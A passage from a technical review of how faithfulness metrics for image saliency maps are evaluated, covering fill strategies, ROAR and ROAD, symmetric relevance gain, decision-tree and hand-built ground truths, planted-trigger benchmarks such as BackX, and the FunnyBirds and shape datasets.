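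Filling the removed region with a generative model produces natural-looking pictures, but Picard and colleagues object that the model can put back what deletion removed. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so deletion removes the snow first. The generative model then works from what is left of the picture and paints more snow. The classifier's confidence stays high, and the faithful map gets a bad score. In another example, two very different masks led to almost the same reconstruction, so the maps behind them would have had similar deletion scores.

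They conclude that a fill should depend on the classifier rather than the picture, because a grey patch that looks empty to a person may count as evidence to a network. They therefore search for a picture that brings every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer receives almost no information. To keep this picture natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting picture looks quite different for different networks, and its pixels replace the removed ones.

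This fill removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. However, the search aims for zero activations only when the fill covers the whole picture, and most steps of deletion mix it with parts of a photograph. Picard and colleagues found a better compromise between the two demands in such mixtures too, but some conflict remained. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible picture. Most importantly, they tested the fill against these two demands and not against pixels the classifier is known to use, so it is still unclear whether deletion with this fill ranks saliency methods correctly.

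### ROAR: training the classifier again

Hooker and colleagues leave the fill alone and change the classifier. Their metric, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
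5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The better the saliency method, the faster the accuracy should fall. The new classifier was trained on pictures with grey holes, so the holes alone should no longer cause errors.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model soon fell as features were removed, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed. This is good evidence that retraining can remove the side effects of a fill, although a linear model with 16 inputs is much simpler than an image classifier.

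In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, three popular methods did worse than a random ordering of pixels: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. These methods had seemed to work when the networks weren't retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many maps made from noisy copies of the picture, did far better than random. The experiment needed 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

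One objection is that the retrained classifier isn't the one that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that contrast two classes, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That argument is reasonable, but it is much weaker when accuracy doesn't drop.

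The hospital classifier relies on a printed cross. If its maps are faithful, ROAR would erase the cross from every training picture, and the new classifier would learn to detect the tumour itself. Accuracy might hardly change, so the faithful maps would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues address the general problem of redundant features by arguing that accuracy should drop sharply once all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal. But a faithful map of this classifier gives the tumour no importance, so the tumour might be among the last things removed.

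The other objection is that the shape or position of the holes can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained classifier can then get the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a poor score.

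Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks. On CIFAR-10, masks from a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the picture were enough for an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with about 85% for full pictures. This leak raises accuracy after removal, which counts against a method under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, this version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four under MoRF and the best under LeRF. Fine-tuning the classifier on randomly masked pictures would avoid the leak, since the masks would be unrelated to the class, but it would still change the classifier.

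### ROAD: filling from the neighbours

Rong and colleagues' own remedy is a fill that makes the holes hard to find. It assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the removed pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the computer solves the equations for all the unknown values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels by checking for exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation. A small network trained to detect filled pixels made almost no errors when they were filled with the mean colour, but many more when they were filled this way.

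They then ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 under each procedure and computed the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

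With the new fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining and named the resulting metric ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one saliency method, against 65 minutes for ROAR. It also avoids the objection that retraining produces a different classifier, because it tests the original one. Experiments on Food-101, which has larger photographs, supported the results.

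Rong and colleagues report the MoRF and LeRF curves separately. Later work, including the metric ARCC by Domeniconi and colleagues, uses the difference between them as a single score:

ROAD score = average over the removal levels of (confidence after LeRF removal − confidence after MoRF removal)

Higher is better, and a random order scores about zero.

The rise from no correlation to about 0.6 is a large improvement. But all eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop, which tend to give grainy maps, so we can learn little from the experiment about how ROAD handles the smooth blobs of CAM methods. Agreement between the two removal orders also doesn't prove that the ranking is correct. Rong and colleagues themselves doubt that perfect agreement would be desirable, since one method may be particularly good at finding the pixels that don't matter.

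The fill may also work too well on scattered pixels. On CIFAR-10, the values of direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89, so the fill gives an isolated missing pixel a value close to its original one. If a map marks scattered pixels, the fill therefore restores much of what deletion was meant to remove. If it marks one compact region, the fill leaves the inside of that region smooth and without detail. ROAD may therefore favour smooth maps, whereas deletion with an ordinary fill favoured grainy ones in the tests by Stassin and colleagues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map adds no information about the classifier, so a metric shouldn't reward it.

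### Subtracting one removal order from the other

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) explain why subtracting MoRF from LeRF should give steadier rankings, whatever the fill. They start by removing patches in random order and call the average area under the resulting confidence curve R-OMS, shortened here to R. R is close to 0 if the fill is harsh, because confidence collapses at once, and close to 1 if the fill is gentle.

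A good map should have a MoRF curve below the random one, but it can be at most R below it, because confidence can't be negative. In the same way, the LeRF curve can be at most 1 − R above it. With a harsh fill, MoRF therefore has little room to separate good methods from bad ones, and with a gentle fill LeRF has little. Adding the two gains gives what Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

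SRG = (LeRF area − R) + (R − MoRF area) = LeRF area − MoRF area

R cancels out, so the best possible score is 1 for every fill. The ROAD score uses the same subtraction, but with a prescribed fill.

They tested it with five fills, four patch counts between 25 and 5,000, and two differently trained versions of ResNet50, which makes 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked six saliency methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures. MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF 23. Blücher and colleagues note that someone who wanted a particular method to win could pick the set-up that suited it. SRG produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. SRG's scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which works much like deep Taylor decomposition, the variance across set-ups was 0.0110 with MoRF, 0.0128 with LeRF and 0.0005 with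 SRG.

A separate test also supported this explanation. If R limits how well each order can separate the methods, the gaps between their MoRF curves should grow with R, and the gaps between their LeRF curves should shrink. The correlation with R was 0.88 for the MoRF gaps and −0.92 for the LeRF gaps.

R varied more with the type of fill than with the network or with the number or shape of the patches. It was highest when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled in the missing patches. It was low when the patches came from another training photograph, even though each patch looked natural, probably because the two photographs gave the classifier conflicting evidence. A version of ResNet50 trained on many kinds of altered pictures stayed confident when mean-colour patches covered much of the picture, but the standard version did not. One therefore can't judge by eye whether a fill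 will disturb a classifier. In a vision transformer, leaving patches out of the computation gave R values close to the diffusion model's, which gives some support to the attention masking that Poolpol and colleagues used.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high R as a sign that a fill is reliable, but by the standard of Picard and colleagues, it could equally be a sign of failure. If the generative model repaints the snow behind the husky, the classifier stays confident and R is high, even though the evidence is still in the picture. A high R alone therefore can't show whether the fill avoided damaging the image or failed to remove the evidence.

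The fill can also favour a saliency method that uses the same one. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with various fills and scored them by SRG, using a simple inpainting algorithm as the metric's fill. Shapley values made with that algorithm scored 0.47, and those made with the mean colour scored 0.40. The best other type of method, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35, so Shapley values beat it even without a matching fill. But the 0.07 advantage from matching the fill is larger than the gap between second and third place.

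Picard and colleagues dispute that SRG solves the problem. They computed it for 12 saliency methods and ten fills on ResNet50 and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got a different result by choosing fills that didn't remove enough information. That may be part of the reason, but those fills included patches from other photographs, which quickly destroyed the classifier's confidence. Picard and colleagues also ranked twice as many methods, which probably produced more near-ties that a change of fill could reverse.

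The subtraction removes the average harshness of a fill, but not an artefact tied to one place in the picture. On the four-patch classifier without the artefact, SRG is 0.40 for the correct order a, b, c, d and 0 for d, a, b, c. If blackening d lowers the score by 0.5, the correct order gets 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 and the wrong one gets 0.50 − 0.275 = 0.225. The wrong order now wins by much more than it did on deletion alone. If several fills disturbed the classifier at d in the same way, SRG would give the same wrong ranking for all of them.

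## Models whose used pixels are known: decision trees and planted triggers

In the tests described so far, researchers did not know which pixels the classifier used. They can find out, but they need an unusual classifier. They can pick a model simple enough to read, set a network's weights by hand, or train a network to react to a pattern they have added to the images.

### Decision trees that name the pixels they read

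*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees. Each tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests, each on the brightness of one pixel, and the result of each test determines the next. After the last test, the tree returns a number. The pixels tested along this path are the only ones it reads for that picture.

They worked with two sets of 52,000 artificial pictures, each 128 by 128 pixels, and kept 2,000 of each set for testing. The first set shows circles, squares and crosses on a black background. The tree has to predict a label that depends on how many there are of each shape:

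label = 1/2 × sin(π/2 × circles) + 1/4 × sin(π/2 × squares) + 1/6 × sin(π/2 × crosses)

One circle therefore adds 0.5, two add nothing and three subtract 0.5. The second set puts the same shapes on backgrounds taken from 5,640 images of textures. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, had built it to be harder and more varied than the black one. The trees predicted the labels poorly, with an average error of about 0.26 on both sets for labels that run from −0.92 to 0.92, but they can still be used to test faithfulness.

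The map gives every pixel on the path a weight based on impurity, which measures how mixed the training labels still were when the tree asked about that pixel. All other pixels get zero, so the map is a handful of dots scattered among 16,384 pixels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat it as perfect and scored it with four metrics. Region perturbation is AOPC computed on patches. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

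| Metric | Value they expect for a perfect map | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.34) |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.49 (0.35) |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.16) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.64) | 86,300,000 |

None of the metrics gave the perfect maps a perfect score, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. That conclusion may be right, but these numbers support it less well than they seem to.

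### What a perfect map should score

Region perturbation has the clearest problem, because a perfect map need not score 1. The metric averages how far the output falls as patches disappear, and the size of that fall is limited. In the additive four-patch classifier, the correct order scored 0.56. A tree returns an average of training labels, so if its output for a picture starts at 0.25 and settles at 0 as the picture goes black, no map can score above 0.25. If the output starts below zero, removing the right pixels may raise it, and a perfect map then scores below zero. An average of 0.22 might therefore be close to the best possible. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also write that all four metrics did worse on the textured pictures, but region perturbation did very slightly better.

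Infidelity depends on the scale of the map, and impurity weights aren't in the same units as the tree's output, so the infidelity values have little to do with the trees. A tree's output can't change by more than 1.83, the distance between the lowest and highest labels, so a blank map, which always predicts no change, would have a squared error of at most 3.36. The supposedly perfect maps had larger errors than that on both sets, and on the textured pictures they must have predicted changes in the thousands.

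The average for the textured pictures is also fragile. The largest value was 47.8 billion, so a single picture supplied more than a quarter of the average. (The standard deviation in the paper, 11 billion, must be a slip, because non-negative numbers with this average and this maximum can't have one much above 2 billion.)

The two correlations are better evidence because neither depends on the scale of the map. But they do depend on the relative weights of the patches, which the path doesn't determine. For example, a tree can compute the additive classifier by splitting on a first and then on b. If all combinations of a and b are equally common in the training data, the variance of the output, a usual measure of impurity for numerical labels, is 0.08 at the first split and 0.04 at the second. If the weight of a patch is the impurity at its split, a gets twice the weight of b. If the weight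 is the amount by which the split reduces the impurity, both get 0.04. Splitting on b first would produce the same classifier, but the first rule would then give b twice the weight of a.

For a picture with both patches present, the faithfulness estimate gives the equal weights a score of 1 and the two-to-one weights 0.90. The equal weights should score higher, because the two patches have the same effect. The weights could therefore explain some of the shortfall from 1 in the experiment. The rule is also not easy to check, because the paper lists Gini impurity among its settings, and that measure applies to classes, whereas these trees predict numbers.

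A harder problem is deciding what counts as using a pixel. Suppose a picture contains a, and b is already black. The tree tests both patches, and the result for b helps determine its output of 0.5, but blackening b changes nothing. A map that marks a and b equally therefore gets a faithfulness estimate of 0.58, while a map that marks only a gets 1. On pictures with black backgrounds, a tree must often test pixels that are already black, so a metric that removes pixels by blackening them will tend to penalize a map that marks every pixel the tree tested.

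### What the trees do show

Even with these objections, the fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 matters, because the maps on both sets were made by the same rule and show exactly the pixels that the tree read. Someone who saw a score of 0.30 on an ordinary classifier would probably conclude that the map was poor, and here that would be wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.34, many maps in the lower-scoring set must have had a correlation below zero.

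Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the fall to out-of-distribution inputs. Blackened pixels blend into a black background but stand out against a texture. The mechanism is probably simpler for a tree than for a neural network. A blackened pixel can send the picture down another branch, where the tree reads pixels not on the original path. Removing several pixels together can then have effects that a map of the original path can't predict. This would also explain why faithfulness correlation, which removes pixels in groups, fell further than the faithfulness estimate, which removes them one at a time. But the two sets required different trees, so the backgrounds are not the only thing that changed.

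The study's biggest gap is that it scores only the perfect maps. A metric that gave every perfect map 0.3 and every bad map 0.1 would be excellent for choosing between saliency methods, which is what most people want a metric for, even though its scores would be useless as absolute grades. To test whether these metrics can do that, the experimenters needed to score worse maps of the same trees, even random ones.

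They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the trees. Many classifiers have a class for everything that doesn't fit another class, such as "healthy" in a test for a disease. If a damaged scan of a healthy patient still counts as healthy, removing pixels never lowers the confidence, so the metrics have no drop to measure. This is a good reason to be cautious about using these metrics on medical classifiers, which often have only two or three classes.

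The results are also hard to generalize to other models. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels into patterns, while these trees use isolated pixels from all over the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues themselves note that the maps look odd.

### A network with its weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023; a different Zhang from the one behind Opti-CAM) uses a model closer to an ordinary network. It is a convolutional network that names the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background, and Zhang and colleagues chose every weight themselves. The early layers check whether a pixel exactly matches the red, green and blue values of a listed colour, and the later layers count the matches. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Each pixel of a listed colour affects the count equally and the background has no effect,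 so the design determines the ground-truth map.

The researchers set the weights by hand because training does not guarantee that a network will use the pixels its designers intend. In one of their trials, a trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures while ignoring the objects in the centre, which its designers had meant it to use.

Unfamiliar colours don't affect a hand-built network's output because it doesn't count them. Trained networks are less predictable, so Zhang and colleagues made a second version with extra channels that respond to any unlisted colour and feed into the count through random connections. Filling a removed pixel with an unfamiliar colour then changes the output, even though that colour shouldn't affect the count. The two versions otherwise do the same job, so comparing them shows how much this disturbance harms a metric.

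They ranked saliency methods by how well the maps matched the ground truth, ranked them again with three metrics, and computed the rank correlation between the two. Sensitivity-N is a close relative of faithfulness correlation:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

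This experiment, unlike the one with trees, tests whether metrics rank saliency methods correctly. For the erratic network, the ranking from insertion was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This is consistent with Picard and colleagues' finding that insertion relies heavily on out-of-distribution images.

Even with the calm network, insertion reached only 0.42, so strange inputs can't fully explain its low agreement with the reference ranking. The way the reference ranking is computed may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues measure the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of the map's total score that falls on the right pixels with how fully the map covers those pixels. F1 depends on the sizes of the scores, which insertion and deletion ignore. With each map scaled so that its highest score is 1, as Zhang and colleagues do, the four-patch maps (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1,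 0.05, 0) have F1 scores of 1 and 0.70, although they tied on insertion and deletion. Sensitivity-N also uses the sizes, and it agreed best with the reference ranking.

The designers also chose how erratically the model behaves, and nobody knows how this compares with a real network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. Their experiments did not include Average Drop.

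### Planted triggers

Planted triggers let experimenters test saliency maps on a trained network with real photographs. They train the network to give one fixed class whenever a small pattern, the trigger, is in the picture, and to classify all other pictures normally. If a photograph of a harvester gets the right class without the pattern and the fixed class with it, the pattern must be responsible, and a faithful map of the fixed class should mark it. The white circle that Schinagl and colleagues added to pictures of sunglasses worked in much the same way.

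*What Do You See?*, the source of the picture where the map marked hay instead of a yellow square, tested seven saliency methods on 36 such networks. These were versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Half reacted to a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at random. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture, and each trigger led to a different class.

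For each of 100 ImageNet pictures, the researchers drew a box around the most salient region of the map. They measured its overlap with the trigger, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. They also replaced everything inside the box with the original photograph and checked whether the network returned to the right class. They called the share of pictures on which it did the recovering rate. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel square in the corner, where higher is better in both columns. LIME covers parts of the picture at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses:

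| Saliency method | Overlap with the trigger | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Grad-CAM came last on overlap and first on recovery. Its blurry maps produced a large box that contained the whole trigger and many other pixels, so restoring the box always removed the trigger. Like Average Drop, recovery doesn't penalise an oversized map, but overlap does.

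LIME had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers, but on only 8 of the 18 with a single trigger. Its average overlap never rose above 0.70 on any network, so *What Do You See?* goes too far in claiming that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger.

The recovering rate has one big advantage over ordinary deletion because the experimenters know what was underneath the trigger and don't have to invent a fill. Removing the trigger leaves a normal photograph.

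The trigger is not an exact ground truth, because a network may not use all of its pixels. The experiments showed that a few leftover trigger pixels can be enough to produce the fixed class. In one example, the map for AlexNet marked nearly all of a small trigger, and the network still gave the wrong class after the repair. Such a network resembles the "either" classifier, in which one of two patches is sufficient. It may have learned to detect an edge or a corner of the square. On VGG-16, the gradient maps of large triggers marked only the region around the edges. This counted as a failure, but the maps may have been partly correct about what the network detects.

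### The conditions behind BackX

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents a more careful version called BackX. The paper begins with four conditions that a trustworthy benchmark should meet. The benchmark should leave the classifier unchanged, unlike ROAR, and keep the pictures similar to the training data, unlike deletion and insertion. It should also have a known right answer to compare the map with, and its score should change whenever the map gets better or worse.

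The BackX paper gives each benchmark up to one point per condition. Deletion and insertion get 2 points, ROAR 2, ROAD 2.5 and BackX 3.5. The conditions are sensible, but the ranking is weak evidence because the paper assigns the points by argument rather than experiment, and BackX is its own benchmark. The paper also objects that *What Do You See?* can't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change of class.

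BackX takes a picture containing the trigger and replaces the few per cent of pixels the map ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean picture, then replaces more in the map's order. It records how often the network still gives the fixed class and what share of the trigger the top pixels cover. A further score checks both whether the output for the fixed class falls and whether the output for the right class recovers. This score is meant to catch maps that merely mark pixels where any change would disrupt the network's output.

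Yang and colleagues tested nine saliency methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. With a half-transparent trigger and ResNet-18, methods that score individual pixels generally did better than CAM methods. Plain gradients and related methods did best on CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients and related methods did best on GTSRB. The results depended on settings such as whether the map explains the logit or the confidence, and for each family of methods they chose the settings that worked best on BackX.

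They also tried invisible triggers, which spread faint changes over the picture, but left out ImageNet because restoring pixels at random easily disabled the trigger there. Random maps also did surprisingly well on deletion in the tests by Stassin and colleagues. Evidently, random maps can do well even with realistic pictures and a planted trigger when the trigger is spread out and fragile.

Yang and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that making the trigger more visible did not help the maps find it. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network hardly has to adjust its weights. If the network needs only a few pixels of a clear trigger, a faithful map would mark only those pixels and so cover less of the trigger.

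### Have triggers tested the metrics?

Both studies use triggers to judge saliency methods, but neither tests whether Average Drop, deletion or any other existing metric gives a good score to a map that marks the trigger and a bad score to one that misses it. This experiment would be fairly easy because the networks and the right answers already exist, but no one seems to have published it for images.

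*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to answering this question. It compares new trigger-based tests with three older ones that use the top 10% of a map's pixels. One older test removes these pixels, another shows them alone on a black background, and the third pastes them into a different picture. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the older tests clearly separated good saliency methods from bad ones. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, removing random pixels lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing the pixels chosen by most of the ten saliency methods.

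He and colleagues also ran a detector for out-of-distribution inputs on the CIFAR-10 pictures. It flagged 10% of the untouched pictures, 64% of those with the top pixels removed and 99.99% of those showing only the top pixels on black. The last result is a problem for Average Drop, which also judges a map by what remains visible against black, although its soft masks usually leave more than a tenth of the picture visible.

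This tests metrics, but it uses a random map rather than the trigger as the standard of comparison. Only the new tests use the triggers. In one, the experimenters reveal the trigger bit by bit and check whether the map covers more of it as the network's confidence in the fixed class rises. In another, they save the network at several stages as it learns the trigger and check whether the maps shift towards it. Each test gives a correlation, and higher is better. In the published examples, plain gradients scored −0.880 on the first test and 0.979 on the second, so even two metrics built around the same kind of known cause can give opposite results for the same saliency method.

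*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers edit a language model so that the reason for its answer is known, then test whether a metric rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. All the metrics tested often did no better than chance. Explanations in words differ too much from saliency maps for this result to apply to them, but the same design could be used to test saliency metrics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cautions that the right answers in such experiments still depend on the task and intervention.

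That caution also applies to triggers, although the networks are otherwise fairly normal. The CIFAR-10 classifier that He and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of clean pictures, whether or not its training included the trigger. But we know what it uses only when the trigger is present, and then a small, artificial pattern overrides everything else in the picture. When the same network recognises an ordinary frog, it probably combines many weak, overlapping cues, and nobody knows which pixels those are. A metric could therefore pass every trigger test and still fail on ordinary pictures.

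## Shapes on busy backgrounds and synthetic birds: a direct comparison of metrics

Domeniconi and colleagues built images in which only one part of each picture can reveal its class, rather than adding a trigger to existing photographs. They then asked which metrics give their best scores to the maps that mark the right pixels, a question the trigger studies had left open.

Each of their pictures contains a circle, a square or a triangle, either filled or empty, which gives six classes. The shape has a random colour, size, angle and position, and the background is a scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which are crowded with tiny figures. All six classes use the same range of scenes, and the scenes in the test pictures don't appear in training. A network that looked only at the background would therefore be right about one time in six, if the classes are equally common. The four networks,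 the same types as in the test with trivial maps, were right about 99% of the time, so Domeniconi and colleagues assume that they rely on the shape. Their ground-truth map, or mask, marks only the shape.

They made maps with ten saliency methods. Five were CAM methods, including Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and the other five included LIME and Integrated Gradients. They measured how well each map matched the mask by cosine similarity:

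cosine similarity = Σ (map × mask) / ( √Σ map² × √Σ mask² )

The sums run over all pixels. The result is 1 if the map's scores are proportional to the mask, and 0 if the map's scores are all zero on the shape. The more strongly a metric's scores correlate with this similarity, the better the metric matches the assumed right answer.

### ARCC first, Average Drop last

One of the metrics was their own ARCC, the version of ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

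ARCC = 3 / [ 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD ]

They averaged ROAD, which compares the two removal orders, over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture. As with ADCC, a higher score is better.

On the shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with cosine similarity and Average Drop had the lowest. Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds that has its own score for saliency methods. There, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, given how much the results varied between the four networks, and Average Drop was last again.

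They also illustrate why they prefer ARCC to ROAD by raising every score in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. This keeps the order of the pixels but brightens the weak ones, so a score of 0.01 becomes 0.56. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, because ROAD depends only on the order, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC's formula implies that the original map's Complexity was at most 0.17. If Coherency hardly changed, most of the fall came from higher Complexity.

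The example shows that ARCC responds to the values in a map, but it can still score a worse map higher. On the additive four-patch classifier, the correct map is (1, 1, 0, 0) after rescaling, and a distorted map, (1, 0.1, 0.05, 0), keeps the same order. ROAD is 0.53 for both maps if we remove one, two and three patches. If Coherency is also 1 for both, ARCC is 0.62 for the correct map and 0.70 for the distorted one, whose score is higher because its values have a smaller sum. Cosine similarity scores the correct map higher, at 1 against 0.77.

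### How FunnyBirds scores a map

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset so that they could remove things from a picture without leaving a hole. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, selected from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails. They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. Each picture shows a bird rendered from a random angle, with random lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures.

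To remove a beak, the computer renders the scene again without it, which gives a complete picture of a beakless bird and avoids the need to choose a fill. Such a picture would still be out of distribution for a network trained only on whole birds, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set. If several species fit the remaining parts, the network learns to give them equal probability. Together, these steps remove the problem of out-of-distribution inputs more thoroughly than any of the fills discussed earlier, but they work only for images that can be rendered again.

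The score is the average of three components, each between 0 and 1. All three work on parts instead of pixels. A part's importance is the sum of the map's scores within it, and the part counts as important if that sum is at least a certain share of the map's total.

Completeness asks whether the map marks the right parts. It combines four checks:

- The important parts should include a set of parts that is enough to identify the species.
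- If only the important parts remain, the network should give the same answer.
- If the important parts disappear, the network should change its answer.
- The map shouldn't mark parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

The last check counts for half of the component. A map that marked every part and every background object would probably pass the first three checks and fail the last, so it would score about 0.5.

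Correctness measures how well the map ranks the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues remove each part alone and record how far the logit falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the importance the map assigns to each part, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation.

Contrastivity measures whether the map changes when it is made for a different class. The test compares maps of the same picture for two other species, each of which shares exactly two parts with the bird shown. If the first species shares the beak and feet and the second shares the wings and tail, the first map should give more importance to the beak and feet than the second map does, and less to the wings and tail.

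Hesse and colleagues used this to test saliency methods, not metrics, in 24 combinations of method and network. Correctness was weak throughout. The methods found the important areas fairly well but did not reliably estimate how important each one was. The methods' ranking also varied by network.

### What 99% accuracy proves

The networks' accuracy on the shapes shows that they can't be relying on the background alone, but they may still use only part of the shape, or use the background as well.

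A network could identify a triangle from one corner, or a filled circle from part of its edge and a little of its inside. A faithful map would then mark only those pixels. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise the same objection to measures that reward a map for covering a whole object, since a trained classifier may rely on only part of it. For empty shapes, a mask that covers only the drawn line leaves out some of the evidence, because an empty circle differs from a filled one in having the background visible inside it.

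A classifier can have good reason to use a pixel that is unrelated to the class. Suppose patch a is bright for one class and dark for the other, but its brightness also depends on the lighting, while patch d shows only the lighting. The best classifier subtracts d from a to remove the effect of the lighting, so changing d changes the output even though d by itself doesn't predict the class. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that marking the background is "definitely an error" because the background doesn't predict the class.

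Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing saliency methods, applies the term to pixels outside the shape of interest that correlate with pixels inside it. Similarly, the early layers of a convolutional network typically find edges by subtracting the pixels on one side from those on the other, so the pixels just outside a shape affect the output as well as those just inside.

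Researchers disagree about whether a good map should mark suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark with block shapes hidden in noise, treats marking them as a mistake and doubts that faithfulness metrics can replace a direct measure of correctness. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) likewise criticises removing features one by one because this gives importance to a suppressor. The concern is that people will assume a marked pixel is related to the class. That is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the data, but if the question is which pixels the classifier uses, a map that marks the suppressor is right, and so is a metric that rewards it.

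Some benchmark papers argue that suitable data can make a model use the same features that predict the class. *OpenXAI* (2022) claims a theoretical guarantee that any accurate model trained on its artificial data will follow the known answer about which features matter, provided that, among other conditions, the features are independent of each other. The pixels of a circle don't meet this condition, because a few of them are enough to predict most of the others. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes the stricter view that only handcrafted networks are guaranteed to behave as intended, so it pairs them with artificial data. By that standard, the mask in the shapes test is a good guess about which pixels the classifier uses.

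The mask is probably good enough to expose a very bad metric, because a map that marks a distant corner of the scene is almost certainly wrong, whatever part of the triangle the network uses. It is less useful for choosing between two metrics when the difference depends on exactly how much of the shape, or how wide a border around it, a map should mark.

### How the measure of similarity affects the result

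Cosine similarity also favors some kinds of maps over others. Suppose a shape covers 2% of the picture, and each map below gives the same score to every pixel it marks and zero to the rest. The last column shows relevance mass accuracy, Arras and colleagues' term for the share of a map's total score that falls on the object.

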